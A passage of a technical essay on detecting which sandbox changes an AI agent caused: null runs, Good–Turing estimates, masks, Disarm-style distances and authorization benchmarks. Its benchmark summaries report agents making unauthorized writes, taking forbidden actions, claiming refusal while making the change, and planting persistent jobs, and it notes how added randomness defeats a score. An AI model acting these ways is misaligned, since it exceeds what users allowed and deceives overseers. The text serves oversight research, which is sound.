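This is 3.3 after 10 null runs, 2.2 after 30 and 0.5 after 100. It falls below 0.1 only after about 183 runs. With 30 null runs, the operator would see the agent's three files and about two others, and could not tell which are which using the null runs alone.

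The operator of a real sandbox doesn't know how many occasional paths exist or how often each one changes, but the Good–Turing estimate requires neither number. It estimates the chance that the next observation belongs to a category nobody has seen yet. *STADS* (2018) applies it to software testing, where it estimates the chance that the next test input makes a program do something new. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) adds that if no test has revealed an error so far, this estimate is an upper bound on the chance that the next test will reveal one.

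A null run changes many paths at once, so the more useful quantity is the number of new paths in the next run. Ayed, Battiston and colleagues (2019), in *A Good-Turing estimator for feature allocation models*, study this version. Their estimate is

number of paths seen in exactly one run / n.

To see why it works, suppose path j changes with probability p_j. To be new in run n + 1, the path must stay unchanged n times and then change, so the expected number of new paths is

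Σ_j p_j(1 − p_j)ⁿ.

The expected number of paths that change in exactly one of the first n runs is

Σ_j n p_j(1 − p_j)ⁿ⁻¹.

Dividing the second sum by n gives the first sum, except that the exponent is n − 1 instead of n. The estimate is therefore slightly too high on average, but the operator can compute it without knowing any of the probabilities.

Ayed and colleagues also show that the estimate has a simple interpretation. Take each null run in turn, pretend that it is the new one, and count the paths that appear in it but in none of the others. The average of these counts is exactly the Good–Turing estimate. For the constructed example, the expected values are:

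| Null runs | Occasional paths seen at least once | Seen in exactly one run | Good–Turing estimate | Expected new paths in the next run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 37 | 33 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 30 | 91 | 67 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| 100 | 173 | 54 | 0.54 | 0.53 |
| 183 | 195 | 19 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

After 30 null runs, the next run has an 89% chance of containing a background path that appeared in no earlier run. After 100 runs, the chance is still 41%. Treating every such path as evidence against the agent would therefore lead to frequent false accusations.

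Ayed and colleagues also used the method on real genetic data, where each person's genome corresponds to a run and each variant to a path. For one group of European descent, they estimated that the next person would add 55.6 new variants after 20 people and 22.3 after 40. The 95% confidence interval for the first estimate ran from 38.7 to 88.9, so it is a better guide to scale than to the exact number. Calculating the interval requires only the number of variants seen in total, exactly once and exactly twice.

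### When null runs resemble one another too much

The sample-size formulas assume that the null runs are independent and have the same background as the agent run. Runs on the same day or the same host are often not independent. Suppose a distributor publishes a package update on 5% of days. An operator who makes 59 null runs on one day has a 95% chance of missing the update, because all 59 share that day's conditions. Spreading the runs over 59 days would reduce that chance to 5%.

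Usually the dependence is only partial. If the operator makes m runs per day and the totals of two runs on the same day have correlation ρ, then for estimating the average total, n runs are worth about

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With 20 runs on each of three days and ρ = 0.3, the 60 runs are worth only about nine. The same formula applies to groups of runs that share a host.

Laboratories deal with this by spreading blanks over different conditions. The *Evaluation of Detection Capability Implementation Guide* from the Clinical and Laboratory Standards Institute (CLSI) requires a laboratory that checks a limit of blank to measure at least 20 blanks, from at least two samples and over at least three days. Armbruster and Pry, who summarize CLSI's guideline, say that the manufacturers that first set the limit should use at least two instruments and two batches of chemicals. *Development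 and preliminary evaluation toward a new tuberculosis treatment monitoring tool* reports 120 measurements on four blank samples, over three days, with two batches and two instruments.

For a sandbox, the equivalents are different days, hours and hosts, which are easy to neglect when runs are parallel. An operator who can start 32 sandboxes at once could finish 100 one-hour null runs in four hours, but they would all come from the same afternoon. Ten runs on each of ten days would take the same computing time and reveal much more about the background.

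Paths can also depend on one another. Suppose the 200 occasional paths belong to four jobs, each of which runs with probability 0.02 and writes 50 files. The expected total is still 114, but the standard deviation rises from 2 to 14. About 92% of null runs then change exactly 110 paths, and nearly all the others change 160. The Good–Turing estimate is still correct on average, because expected values add even when paths are dependent. But after 30 null runs, the expected 2.2 new paths come from a 4% chance that 50 appear together. Grouping files by the job that writes them describes this variation more realistically.

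Weekly timers are harder to catch by chance. A one-hour run that starts at a random time has about a 1/168 chance of including the start of a weekly job. Fifty-nine such runs would miss the job 70% of the time, and reducing that chance to 5% would take 502 runs. If every null run starts on a weekday morning and the job runs on Sunday night, no number of runs will reveal it. The Good–Turing estimate won't account for it either, because the job has probability zero under the conditions of the null runs. The job could still change the sandbox during an agent's run on a Sunday night.

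Reading the list of timers is much less work than making 502 runs. The operator can then set the clock to shortly before each scheduled job and make a few null runs for each one. Jobs that depend on outside events, such as the publication of a security update, don't appear on a schedule, so detecting them still requires runs on many different days.

The assumption of an unchanged background fails as an image ages. An image that is up to date when built may download dozens of package updates a month later. Suppose this adds one regular path per week in the constructed example. After three weeks, the expected total is 117 and 37% of null runs exceed the old limit of 117, so an agent run made then needs a newer baseline.

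### When to stop and when to renew the baseline

The Good–Turing estimate also helps an operator decide when to stop adding null runs. Ayed and colleagues suggest continuing until the estimate falls below a chosen threshold. Here, the threshold is the number of unexplained background paths the operator is willing to investigate per agent run. Because the estimate fluctuates, an operator who checks it after every run may stop too early on a value that is low by chance. It is more careful to add null runs in blocks of ten, on different days, and to stop when the estimate has been below the threshold after two blocks in a row.

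Ayed and colleagues also describe a rule based on cost, which stops when the expected benefit of another observation is no greater than its price. For null runs, the benefit is time saved on false leads. In the constructed example, one more null run reduces the expected number of false leads per agent run by

4 × 0.98ⁿ − 4 × 0.98ⁿ⁺¹ = 0.08 × 0.98ⁿ.

If the operator plans 50 agent runs and needs ten minutes to investigate each false lead, then after n null runs the next one saves 50 × 10 × 0.08 × 0.98ⁿ = 40 × 0.98ⁿ minutes. If a null run costs as much as five minutes of the operator's time, further null runs stop being worthwhile after about 103 of them. With only five agent runs planned, even the first null run saves just four minutes, so it makes more sense to investigate the false leads as they appear.

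Such a calculation ignores the harm of a wrong accusation or a missed deletion, which may justify many more runs. It also doesn't replace the minimum number of runs needed for a test on totals. An operator who wants Wilks's guarantee needs 59 null runs even if the Good–Turing estimate is already close to zero.

The operator can check an old limit with 20 new null runs, much as laboratories measure 20 fresh blanks. *Validación del reactivo fCAL turbo Buhlmann para la determinación de calprotectina*, which evaluates a test for a marker of inflammation, accepts the manufacturer's limit if at least 17 of 20 blanks are at or below it. A limit that null runs exceed 5% of the time passes this check 98% of the time. The check is lenient, though, because a limit that null runs exceed 20% of the time still passes 41% of the time.

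Looking at paths as well as totals makes the check more sensitive. After 100 null runs of the constructed example, the estimate is 0.54 new paths per run, so 20 fresh runs should produce at most about 11 new paths on average. If they produce 30, or if one new path appears in nearly all of them, the background has probably changed even if the totals stay within the limit.

A reasonable schedule for a sandbox in regular use would be:

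| When | Null runs | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Before the first agent run | About 60 for a limit on totals, more if the Good–Turing estimate is still too high | Whether totals differ between days or hosts |
| With each batch of agent runs | One alongside each agent run | New paths that appear in both kinds of run |
| Monthly, or weekly if the sandbox installs updates from the internet | 20, over at least three days | At least 17 within the limit, and no more new paths than predicted |
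| After a change to the image, the harness or the type of host | A new set | Everything, as for the first set |

The intervals between checks depend on how quickly the sandbox changes. A sandbox that has no network access and always starts from the same snapshot and clock setting may not need a monthly check. If a check fails, the operator should replace the old null runs rather than add to them, because a set that mixes runs from before and after the change would not accurately describe either background.

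### Agent runs need repeats too

Null runs measure only how much the background varies. The agent also varies, often more. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) measured the agent's variation on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software problems taken from real projects. It tested three models with two harnesses at two temperatures, a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its words. Each of the 12 combinations attempted every problem ten times, which produced 60,000 trajectories (complete records of an agent's run).

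The share of problems solved differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points between the best and the worst of ten identical rounds. Even at a temperature of zero, which in theory removes the randomness, one model solved between 19.8% and 25.2% of the problems. Two runs on the same problem typically diverged within the first 1% of the trajectory. In one case, the model's reasoning was identical for 93 tokens, or pieces of text, and then differed by a few words. One run then searched a single file and put its fix in the wrong place, while the other searched a whole directory and solved the problem.

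Bjarnason and colleagues recommend choosing the number of rounds with a power calculation. The same approximation was used earlier to explain why ten runs per condition could reveal only a large slowdown from AgentSpy. With a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the median in their data, reliably detecting a 2-point difference between two agents takes nine rounds per agent, and detecting a 1-point difference takes 36. Each round consists of 500 problems, each scored as a success or failure. The files an agent changes on a single task may vary much more.

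In *Analyzing and Mitigating Cost-Inefficient Behaviors in Coding Agents*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested three ways to make coding agents cheaper. Running every combination of agent, benchmark and method three times would have cost about $7,500, so they ran the eight unmodified baselines three times each and used the variation among those runs as the noise floor. This noise floor applies to an agent's performance, not to background changes in a sandbox. The standard deviation of the success rate was between 0.87 and 4.00 percentage points, and the cost varied by 2.44% to 8.35%.

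They ran most of the modified agents only once. If s is the standard deviation among the baseline runs, the difference between one new run and the average of three baseline runs has a standard error of

s × √(1 + 1/3) ≈ 1.15 s.

Multiplying by 1.645 gives their threshold of 1.90 s. For Claude Code on 200 SWE-bench Verified tasks, the change in cost from a single modified run had to be almost 16% to count as a real effect.

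This threshold assumes that s is known exactly, but Hu and colleagues calculate that a standard deviation from three runs has a relative error of about 52%. Using a t-distribution to account for that error would raise the threshold to about 3.4 s. They checked that the effects they classified as real would still pass with 1.5 times as much noise, but that raises the threshold to only 2.85 s.

They also had to assume that the modified agents varied as much as the baselines. They checked this by running nine of the modified combinations three times each. Eight showed no clear increase in noise, but in the ninth, the cost varied 2.39 times as much as in the baseline. With only three runs on each side, a ratio that large occurs by chance about 15% of the time even if the true noise is equal, so one such case in nine is unsurprising. Three runs are also too few to prove that the noise was equal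 in the other eight. Applying a noise floor from null runs to agent runs requires a similar assumption, which a handful of runs cannot test well.

When the aim is to estimate the agent's average effect on the number of changed paths, additional null runs soon stop helping. Suppose the total varies with a standard deviation of 2 among null runs and 10 among agent runs. With n₀ null runs and n₁ agent runs, all independent, the standard error of the difference between the two averages is

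√(2²/n₀ + 10²/n₁).

Ten null runs and ten agent runs give 3.2. Increasing the null runs to 100 barely changes this, while increasing the agent runs to 20 reduces it to 2.3.

The formula for files that rarely change also applies to the agent's behavior. If an agent deletes a backup in 5% of its runs, a set of ten runs will include no deletion about 60% of the time. If ten runs include no deletion, we can conclude with 95% confidence only that the agent deletes the backup in less than about 26% of runs. More null runs cannot lower that figure, because they don't measure what the agent does.

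## Comparing an agent run with the null runs

After the null runs, the operator has to decide which changes in an agent's run to attribute to the agent. The crudest rule excludes every path that changed in any null run. Finer rules consider how often a path changes, what changed inside it, or how much the run as a whole differs from the null runs. Every rule produces both false alarms, which attribute background drift to the agent, and misses, which attribute the agent's changes to drift.

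### Subtracting every path that a null run changed

Suppose the operator in the constructed example has made 30 null runs of an empty sandbox. The mask, the list of paths to ignore, then contains all 110 regular paths and about 91 of the 200 occasional ones. The agent's run changed 143 paths, and about 31 of them are not in the mask. Of these, 29 are the excess from logins, the harness, and the agent's reading and editing. The other two are false alarms, background changes that did not occur in any null run. If the null runs had included the harness with a silent model, about 16 paths would remain.

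The misses are harder to notice. Suppose the agent also shortened how long the system keeps each backup, from 30 days to 3. That setting is in one of the 110 regular files, where an hourly backup job also records when it last ran. The job rewrites the file in every run, so the file was already among the 143 changed paths, and the mask removes it along with the other 109.

Adding null runs reduces false alarms but increases misses. With 100 null runs instead of 30, the expected number of false alarms falls from 2.2 to 0.5, while the mask grows from about 201 paths to 283. If the agent edits a randomly chosen occasional file, the chance that the mask hides the edit rises from 45% to 87%. Storing the operation with each path, as BareCloud's filter did, helps a little.

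Subtraction also can't reveal changes that the agent prevented. If the agent switched off log rotation, for example, the rotated files would be absent from its changed paths, and subtracting a mask from those paths couldn't bring the missing files to light. The operator therefore needs two lists. If A is the set of paths that changed in the agent's run, U the set that changed in at least one null run, and K the set that changed in every null run, the lists are

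A \ U  and  K \ A,

where the backslash means "in the first set but not in the second". The first list contains unexpected changes and the second contains missing ones. A missing change calls for a closer look before anyone blames the agent. By the rule of three, a file that changed in all 30 null runs might still stay unchanged in up to about 10% of runs.

### Weighting paths by how often they change

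A simple mask treats a file that changed in one null run the same as a file that changed in all 30. Wang, Verbowski and colleagues (2003), in *STRIDER*, used change frequency to find the faulty setting behind a Windows failure. They scored each registry entry lower the more often it changed, reasoning that a machine that had kept working through many changes to an entry was unlikely to fail because of one more. On five computers in daily use, a median of 302 registry values changed per day. Filtering out known noisy entries and those that had changed more than ten times in about 12 weeks reduced the median to 29.

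Their default cutoff was a change frequency of 10%. In the constructed example, this means masking only paths that changed in more than 3 of the 30 null runs. The mask shrinks from about 201 paths to 111, since almost none of the occasional paths change that often. The list for the agent's run grows from about 31 paths to 33. The two extra false alarms are worth accepting because the operator can now see edits to some 90 more files. The operator can also keep every path and sort the list so that paths no null run changed come first.

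Wang and colleagues tested their method on ten real failures reproduced on computers in everyday use. The true cause ranked first in six cases, second or third in three, and fourteenth in one. Frequency contributed less to this success than keeping only the entries that the failing program had read. Comparing a working state with a broken one typically left about 2,000 candidates. Keeping only the entries the program had read left fewer than 20, and the frequency filter then removed a few more.

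The operator can take a similar shortcut with agent runs by keeping only the changed paths that an event log shows the agent's processes opening for writing. This removes most drift, but it also removes changes that the agent caused through another program. Wang and colleagues had the same difficulty when a pop-up blocker made a website malfunction. The blocker ran as a separate process, so a trace of the browser didn't include the setting responsible.

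Frequencies are more informative when the operator repeats the agent's run as well. X's *Diffy* (2015) presents a tool that compares frequencies in this way for web services. The tool sends each request to a new version of a service and to two copies of the old version, and treats disagreements between the old copies as noise. Across all requests, it compares how often the old copies disagree with each other and how often the new version disagrees with one of them. If a field is randomly true or false, both rates are 50%, so Diffy ignores it. Checking each request separately would raise a false alarm on a quarter of them, because the old copies agree half the time and the new version differs from them in half of those cases.

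This comparison has a blind spot. If the new version always returned "true", it would still disagree with a random value half the time, and Diffy would see no difference. Comparing how often each version returns "true", 50% against 100%, would reveal it. In a sandbox, the operator can likewise compare how often each path changes with and without the agent. Suppose a file changed in 1 of 30 null runs and in 5 of 10 agent runs. If the agent had no effect, the chance that at least five of the six changes would fall in the ten agent runs is

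[C(10,5) × C(30,1) + C(10,6)] / C(40,6) ≈ 0.002,

where C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The agent is the likely cause, although an operator who tests 300 paths at this level should expect up to 0.6 false alarms.

Requiring a change to appear in every agent run would be too strict. Khurdi (2026), in *No Task Fails Every Time*, measured damage to databases over 2,128 runs of agents doing customer-service and IT-support work. Three models held back to confirm the findings caused damage in 42 runs. No model did so in every run of any task, and the highest rate was 12 of 16 runs. A filter that kept only changes appearing in every run would have discarded all 42 cases.

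### Comparing contents inside files that always change

None of these path rules finds the shortened backup period with a single agent run, because the file changes even when the agent doesn't touch it. Comparing the file's contents does reveal the shortened period. In all 30 null runs, the time of the last backup differs from the snapshot, but the backup period stays at 30 days, compared with 3 days in the agent's run. If the operator masks only the time, the shortened period appears in the list, which grows from about 31 entries to 32.

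Changes to a masked value stay hidden, and values that vary within a range cause a similar problem. If a log grows by 180 to 220 lines in the null runs, growth of 400 lines stands out, but growth of 210 does not, even if the agent caused 20 of them. To find those 20, the operator would have to compare the lines themselves. Values that vary harmlessly cause false alarms if the operator forgets to mask them.

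A setting can also be hard to separate from background changes when both are stored together. Wang and colleagues report a case in which users of the email program Outlook could not turn off a navigation option. The registry entries that controlled the option held it in a block of binary data with information that changed constantly. The frequency filter had classified these entries as noise, and only further investigation showed that they were the cause. Wang and colleagues call this problem "data coupling", and they afterward gave the entries a very high score by hand. An operator who can't decode a file that mixes data this way should list it as unexamined instead of masking it.

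To decide which database columns to mask, Khurdi repeated runs on separately prepared copies of the same database. Only columns holding clock times differed, and keys and other generated identifiers were byte-identical, so the comparison ignores only a short list of columns. These replays complement null runs because they also show variation in rows that exist only after an agent has acted, such as the creation time of a new order.

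Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu (2026), in *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database*, instead marked every 50th record in the main data sets of their simulated shop as a "canary" that nobody may alter. They identify each canary by a hash of its original fields, so adding a currency field to every order does not count as tampering, but changing a price does. Watching only the canaries would miss 98% of deletions of a single random row, but an agent that deleted 100 random rows would have an 87% chance of hitting at least one canary.

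Their study also includes a library of 22 database mistakes that a script can make without a language model, such as dropping a table, updating too many rows, or creating an administrator account. Such a library could supply the known changes for testing a mask.

### Disarm and the distance between whole runs

Some questions concern the run as a whole. *Detecting Environment-Sensitive Malware*, by Lindorfer, Kolbitsch and Milani Comparetti, describes Disarm, a 2011 system that looked for malware that behaves differently when it detects an analysis sandbox. They ran each program 12 times, three times in each of four Windows sandboxes. The sandboxes differed in language, user account, installed software and whether the monitoring took place inside Windows or from outside.

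The repetitions were necessary because about a quarter of the programs made different lasting changes from one run to the next in the same sandbox. An earlier study by other researchers had treated any difference in lasting changes between environments as evasion. By that standard, 990 of the 1,686 programs in Disarm's large test would have looked suspicious. After accounting for variation within each sandbox, Disarm flagged 431.

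Disarm represents a run as a set of features, each combining an action with the file, registry entry, process, service or network address it affects. It keeps only network activity and actions that leave lasting changes. Before comparing the sets, it normalizes them in six steps:

1. It removes features that also appear when harmless programs such as Notepad and Calculator start.
2. It replaces user names and user identifiers with common labels.
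3. It does the same for hardware identifiers and for folder names that depend on the language of Windows.
4. It replaces random file names with a placeholder if files with the same folder and extension undergo the same actions in every run.
5. It merges repeated actions, such as the infection of one program file after another, into a single feature.
6. It ignores actions that would be impossible or unnecessary in the other sandbox, such as deleting a file that doesn't exist there.

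Disarm then calculates the Jaccard distance between every two runs,

J(a, b) = 1 − |a ∩ b| / |a ∪ b|,

which is the share of all features in either run that the two runs do not have in common. Two runs with ten features each, eight of them shared, have a distance of 1 − 8/12, or about 0.33. If D(i, j) is the largest distance between any run in sandbox i and any run in sandbox j, and D(i, i) the largest distance between two runs in sandbox i, the score is

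E = max over i ≠ j of [D(i, j) − max(D(i, i), D(j, j))].

The subtracted term is a noise floor, but a slightly positive score is still only weak evidence that the program behaves differently in the two sandboxes. Two sandboxes with three runs each give 15 pairs of runs, nine of them between sandboxes. Even if the program behaves the same way in both, the largest of the 15 distances will be between sandboxes 60% of the time.

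Lindorfer and colleagues therefore needed a threshold. They examined 185 programs by hand and found that 43 behaved differently in at least one sandbox. A threshold of 0.4 caught all 43 and wrongly flagged one other program, an accuracy of 99.5%. They chose the threshold on the same 185 programs, so that accuracy is probably optimistic, but every threshold between 0.3 and 0.6 gave more than 95%. Each normalization step improved accuracy. Including actions without lasting effects would have reduced the best possible accuracy to 89.2%. The accuracy on the 1,686 programs in the large test is unknown because nobody had classified them by hand.

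Disarm also treats missing behavior as evidence. When one sandbox is slower, Disarm normally compares only as many features as the slower run produced. It makes an exception when the program quits early or does very little, because that may be how the program evades analysis.

The threshold of 0.4 does not carry over to other sandboxes. In the constructed example, two null runs share about 110 of the 118 paths that change in either, so their distance averages 0.07. The agent's run is about 0.25 from a null run, and the gap of 0.18 is clear but far below the threshold. A better rule is to calculate each run's average distance from the other 30 and check whether the agent's run has the highest. If the agent had no effect, this would happen in about 1 case in 31.

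Whole-run distances miss small changes. A run in which the agent altered one file would be 0.074 from a null run instead of 0.067, well within the usual variation, even if that file held all the customer records. Changes shared by every run can hide larger effects. If every run also changed the same 1,000 cache files, the distance between the agent's run and a null run would fall from 0.25 to 0.03. Lindorfer and colleagues note that malware authors could exploit this, and they suggest counting the differing features without dividing by the total.

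The other way to defeat the score is to add randomness, which raises the floor. Suppose the operator copies Disarm's formula and subtracts the larger of the variation among null runs and the variation among agent runs. If the agent also creates 60 files with random names in each run, its distance from a null run rises to about 0.47. But the distance between two agent runs is now about 0.48, so the score falls below zero and no longer shows the agent's effect. This can happen unintentionally, since many build tools create such files. The operator can fix it by replacing the random names with a placeholder, or by taking the floor from the null runs alone, which the agent's randomness can't raise. With the second fix, a high score shows that the agent's runs differ from the background, but not that they differ in a consistent way.

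### Caused changes and unauthorized changes

A change that exceeds the noise floor probably has a cause other than drift, but it may be exactly what the user asked for. In the constructed example, the user wanted one setting corrected. Suppose the agent's eight deliberate changes are that correction, six temporary files, and a new firewall exception. Adding the shortened backup period, the 32 entries fall into these groups:

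| Entries | Number | Cause | Did the user authorize it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occasional background files | 2 | Background | Does not apply |
| Login records and harness files | 15 | Starting and recording the agent | Yes, by choosing to run the agent |
| Caches and indexes | 6 | The agent's reading | Usually |
| The corrected setting | 1 | The agent | Yes |
| Temporary files | 6 | The agent | Depends on the rules |
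| Firewall exception | 1 | The agent | No |
| Shortened backup period | 1 | The agent | No |

Null runs help with the third column but not with the fourth, which requires a statement of what the agent was allowed to do. SABENCH, the benchmark behind *Task Success Is Not Enough*, includes such a statement in each of its 201 office tasks. The agent works with email, a calendar and support tickets, and each task lists the changes that the user has authorized. If W is the set of changes the agent made, the unauthorized ones are

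W \ (A_explicit ∪ A_implicit),

where A_explicit contains the listed changes and A_implicit covers only trivial bookkeeping, such as marking an email as read after replying to it. When a request is ambiguous, the agent should ask a question first, so any change it makes before asking is unauthorized.

The benchmark takes the agent's successful write operations from the record of its tool calls and replays them in order on a copy of the initial state. Nothing else acts on that copy, so the result contains no drift and the benchmark doesn't need null runs. The program that checks whether the agent completed the task uses this replayed state.

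Eleven models attempted every task once, for a total of 2,211 runs. Unauthorized writes occurred in 15.2% of all runs and in 12.8% of the runs that achieved the user's goal. In one task, the user asked the agent to answer a client's complaint, and four models also commented on a linked support ticket, which nobody had requested. Ambiguous requests accounted for many of the runs with unauthorized writes, with a rate of 38.8% on those tasks and 8.4% on the rest.

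These rates depend on which writes the benchmark counts as unauthorized. If it allowed any extra operation on an item the agent was already permitted to change, the overall rate would be 13.3%. If it counted only writes that people outside the workspace could see, the rate would be 7.6%. Three human judges reviewed 106 writes. They reached a clear majority on 78, and that majority agreed with the benchmark on 72. They reached no clear majority on the other 28, so whether a write was authorized is sometimes a matter of opinion, even when the change and its cause are certain.

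The main limitation for sandbox work is that SABENCH detects only writes made through tool calls. This is enough when each tool performs one defined operation, such as sending an email. But a coding agent may have a single tool that executes shell commands, and Zhong and colleagues note that the text of a command does not show which files it changes. SABENCH's developers acknowledge that finding a coding agent's writes would require a diff. In an ordinary sandbox, that diff would also include drift, so the operator would need null runs again.

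*Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) combines the two kinds of evidence. For tasks that involve files or a terminal, its benchmark compares the final state with a baseline and records shell and file operations. A language model then judges whether the agent took any of the forbidden actions listed for the task. Agents did so in 19.2% of 6,864 runs. In matched pairs of tasks, the rate was 17.9% when the forbidden action would cause direct harm and 20.8% when it would not, a difference that could be due to chance. A test that looked only for harm would therefore miss many violations. But the benchmark checks only for actions that its designers listed in advance, so it would not count an unexpected firewall exception, which a comparison with null runs would reveal.

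The same state diff can represent an authorized or an unauthorized change. One of Khurdi's tasks requires an agent to wait for a review board to approve a change to a computer system. The database entry that moves the change forward would look the same with or without approval. Khurdi also found that models from one family made the change while saying they had refused, so a grader who read only their messages would have recorded a safe refusal.

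An agent can also cause harm by following its instructions. In the database study by Kaya and colleagues, 392 runs ended with a permanent loss of protected rows. In 215 of these, the only loss was a backup copy of the orders table. The instructions for one task were to remove everything not on a list, and the list left out the backup, so an agent that deleted the backup in that task was following its instructions.

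## When the agent's actions change what the background does later

Comparing an agent run with null runs is simplest when the background does the same things in both. But an agent can change what the background does, for example by stopping a scheduled job or saving a file that another program reacts to. The background activity in the null runs then no longer matches that in the agent's run.

Let a stand for everything the agent does during a run. D(a) is the number of paths that its own processes change directly, B(a) is the number that everything else in the sandbox changes after those actions, and B(0) is the number that changes when no agent acts. If no path falls under both D(a) and B(a), an agent run contains D(a) + B(a) changed paths and a null run contains B(0). Subtraction gives

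[D(a) + B(a)] − B(0) = D(a) + [B(a) − B(0)].

D(a) is the agent's direct effect, and B(a) − B(0) is its indirect effect through the background. Subtracting the baseline gives only their sum, the total effect. A total of 10 could mean that the agent changed 10 files itself, that it changed 2 and triggered a job that changed 8, or that it changed 20 and prevented 10 other changes.

### What an average still measures

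Null runs are still useful when the background reacts to the agent. Suppose the operator randomly chooses which sandboxes get an agent and isolates the runs from one another. The average number of changed paths in the agent runs then estimates the average of D(a) + B(a), and the average in the null runs estimates the average of B(0). With enough runs of both kinds, the difference estimates the agent's average total effect up to the end of the observation window. This works even if B(a) differs from B(0). Clinical trials use the same logic, since a drug's measured effect includes the body's response to it.

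The same comparison works for a single path. If a file changes in 2% of null runs and 90% of agent runs, the agent raises the chance of a change by 88 percentage points, whichever program writes the file.

A mask, however, depends on the background staying the same. Suppose a program rewrites five index files whenever a new document appears. In 1 of 30 null runs, another job happens to create a document, so the five files go into the mask. If the agent creates a document in every run, the program rewrites the index each time and the mask hides those changes. If no null run had included a new document, all five files would appear on the list as if the agent had written them.

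The noise floor can be wrong too, because the background may vary more after the agent has acted. Suppose the agent enables an update job that starts in half of the agent runs and writes 40 files each time. The average total rises by 20, and the standard deviation rises from about 2 to about 20. With ten runs on each side, the standard error of the difference between the averages is about 6.4. An operator who assumed that the agent runs varied as little as the null runs would get 0.9. The operator should estimate the variation separately for each kind of run.

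An average also combines the effects of everything the agent did, so it doesn't show which command had which effect. And it leaves out anything that happens after the window closes.

### Five ways to change the background

**Triggered changes** occur when another program reacts to something the agent did. If the agent saves a file in a directory that a backup program watches, the program copies the file and updates its catalog.

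An agent can trigger a change just by reading a page. Kadu, Gopal and colleagues (2026), in *EnvOS*, test agents in software whose records change partway through a task. In one task, the agent books an appointment at a clinic. The first time the clinic's page displays a session's location, the software arms a trigger, and the agent's next request in the booking form moves the session to another location, once and without an announcement. In a null run nobody opens the page, so the session never moves. A comparison with null runs would therefore suggest that the agent had edited the clinic's record, although it only read a page and opened a form.

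Kadu and colleagues avoid this mistake by logging the move separately from the agent's actions. Before testing any model, they also run scripted agents to check that the move happens once and at the right moment. In their main comparisons, the session moves in every condition, and only the information on the confirmation page differs. Claude Opus 5 booked correctly in 0 of 16 tasks when the page showed nothing extra, in 2 when it showed a reminder to check the location, and in 15 when it showed the new location. These differences measure the effect of the information but not the effect of the move, because there is no matching set of runs without the move.

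In some runs, the agent never reaches the trigger. Kadu and colleagues replace these runs in the clinic experiment but count them as failures in a similar experiment with insurance claims. An operator who wants to estimate a total effect should keep them, because whether the agent sets off the change is part of its effect. Dropping runs because of what the agent did in them also undoes the randomization.

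**Suppressed changes** are background changes that the agent prevents, either deliberately, by switching off a job, or by accident. For instance, the agent locks the package database while it installs software, so an update job that starts during the installation may abort.

**Shifted changes** still occur, but at a different time. Suppose a service starts when a 60-minute window opens, and its cleanup job runs 50 minutes after the service starts. In a null run, the cleanup happens at minute 50. If the agent restarts the service at minute 20, the cleanup happens at minute 70, ten minutes after the operator records the final state. The comparison shows the cleanup as missing, although it is only 20 minutes late. A 90-minute window would include it in both runs.

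**Desynchronized random choices** can arise when both runs use the same random seed. A seed fixes a sequence of numbers, and programs take the next number whenever they need one. Suppose a program uses this sequence to decide which of the 200 occasional paths in the constructed example change. It goes through the paths in order, taking one number for each, and changes a path if its number is below 0.02. If one of the agent's commands takes a number first, each path gets the number that the next path had in the null run. About four paths still change, but they are neighbors of the four that changed in the null run. The two runs then differ on about eight paths that the agent did nothing to, as many as with different seeds.

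*Realizing Common Random Numbers* (Buffalo, Pearson and Klein, 2026) describes this problem in epidemic simulations. Its example is a vaccine that has no effect. For each vaccinated person, the simulation takes one extra random number to decide whether the vaccine works. All later events then get different numbers, so the epidemic takes a different course. Averages over many independent seeds remain correct, but comparing two individual runs that share a seed is no longer valid.

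**Postponed changes** happen after the window closes. In *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms*, Jones, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found many actions that can have such effects. They had a language model reword requests for ordinary desktop tasks, keeping them realistic and harmless, until an agent did something harmful or ten rounds had passed. In one case, the user asked for the default volume to be set to maximum and added that the slider kept resetting. The agent wrote the volume setting into a file that runs whenever a terminal opens and added a program that starts at login.

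Jones and colleagues had a model sort the successful cases into groups. With Claude Opus 4.5, 9 of 87 cases fell into a group for lasting background activity, such as scheduled jobs, endless loops and commands that run at login. With Claude Haiku 4.5, 77 of 437 fell into a similar group, which also included programs that watch for changes and edits to startup files. The researchers had selected these cases for harm, so the shares don't show how often agents do this in everyday use.

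*Agents of Chaos* (2026) reports similar behavior after routine requests. One agent with a monitoring task started two scripts that would run forever and announced "Setup Complete!" Another scheduled a job to check for messages indefinitely. An endless loop changes the background both during and after the window, while a daily job may do nothing until the next day.

### A disabled job and a new timer

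Suppose that, in a variant of the constructed example, a run lasts from 10:00 to 11:00. At minute 20, the agent turns off log rotation, which is due at minute 45. At minute 35, it installs a timer that will delete old uploads at three o'clock every night. Turning off rotation removes one link through which the system starts the job, and installing the timer creates three files. In every null run, log rotation changes four paths: three archived logs and a file that records the last rotation. Leaving out the changes from logins, the harness and the agent's reading, the expected numbers are:

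| Source of changed paths | Null run | Agent run |
|---|---|---|
| Regular background without log rotation | 106 | 106 |
| Log rotation | 4 | 0 |
| Occasional background | 4 | 4 |
| The agent's own changes | 0 | 4 |
| Total | 114 | 114 |

Here D(a) is 4, B(a) is 110 and B(0) is 114, so the total effect on the count is 4 + (110 − 114) = 0. The agent's four changes cancel out the four background changes it prevented, so no number of additional runs will make the averages differ.

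Comparing names reveals much more. After 30 null runs, the list of unexpected changes contains the removed link, the three timer files and about two occasional paths that no null run happened to change. The list of missing changes contains the four rotation paths. Because one job writes all four, they amount to a single piece of evidence. Repeating the agent's run strengthens it. If rotation is missing from all of 10 agent runs and present in all of 30 null runs, the chance of such a clean split without any effect of the agent is

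1 / C(40,10) ≈ 1 in 850 million.

An operator who knows Linux would suspect that removing the link stopped the rotation, but the lists don't prove it. They also don't show the nightly deletion, because it first happens 16 hours after the window closes. Until then, the timer appears in the lists only as three small files. An operator who opens them can read the schedule and the command, and so predict the deletion.

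### Letting the sandbox run on

Keeping the sandbox running after the agent stops gives postponed and shifted changes time to appear. In the example, 24 more hours would include the nightly deletion and one round of every daily job. The null runs need the same extra time, or the operator would attribute a full day of maintenance to the agent.

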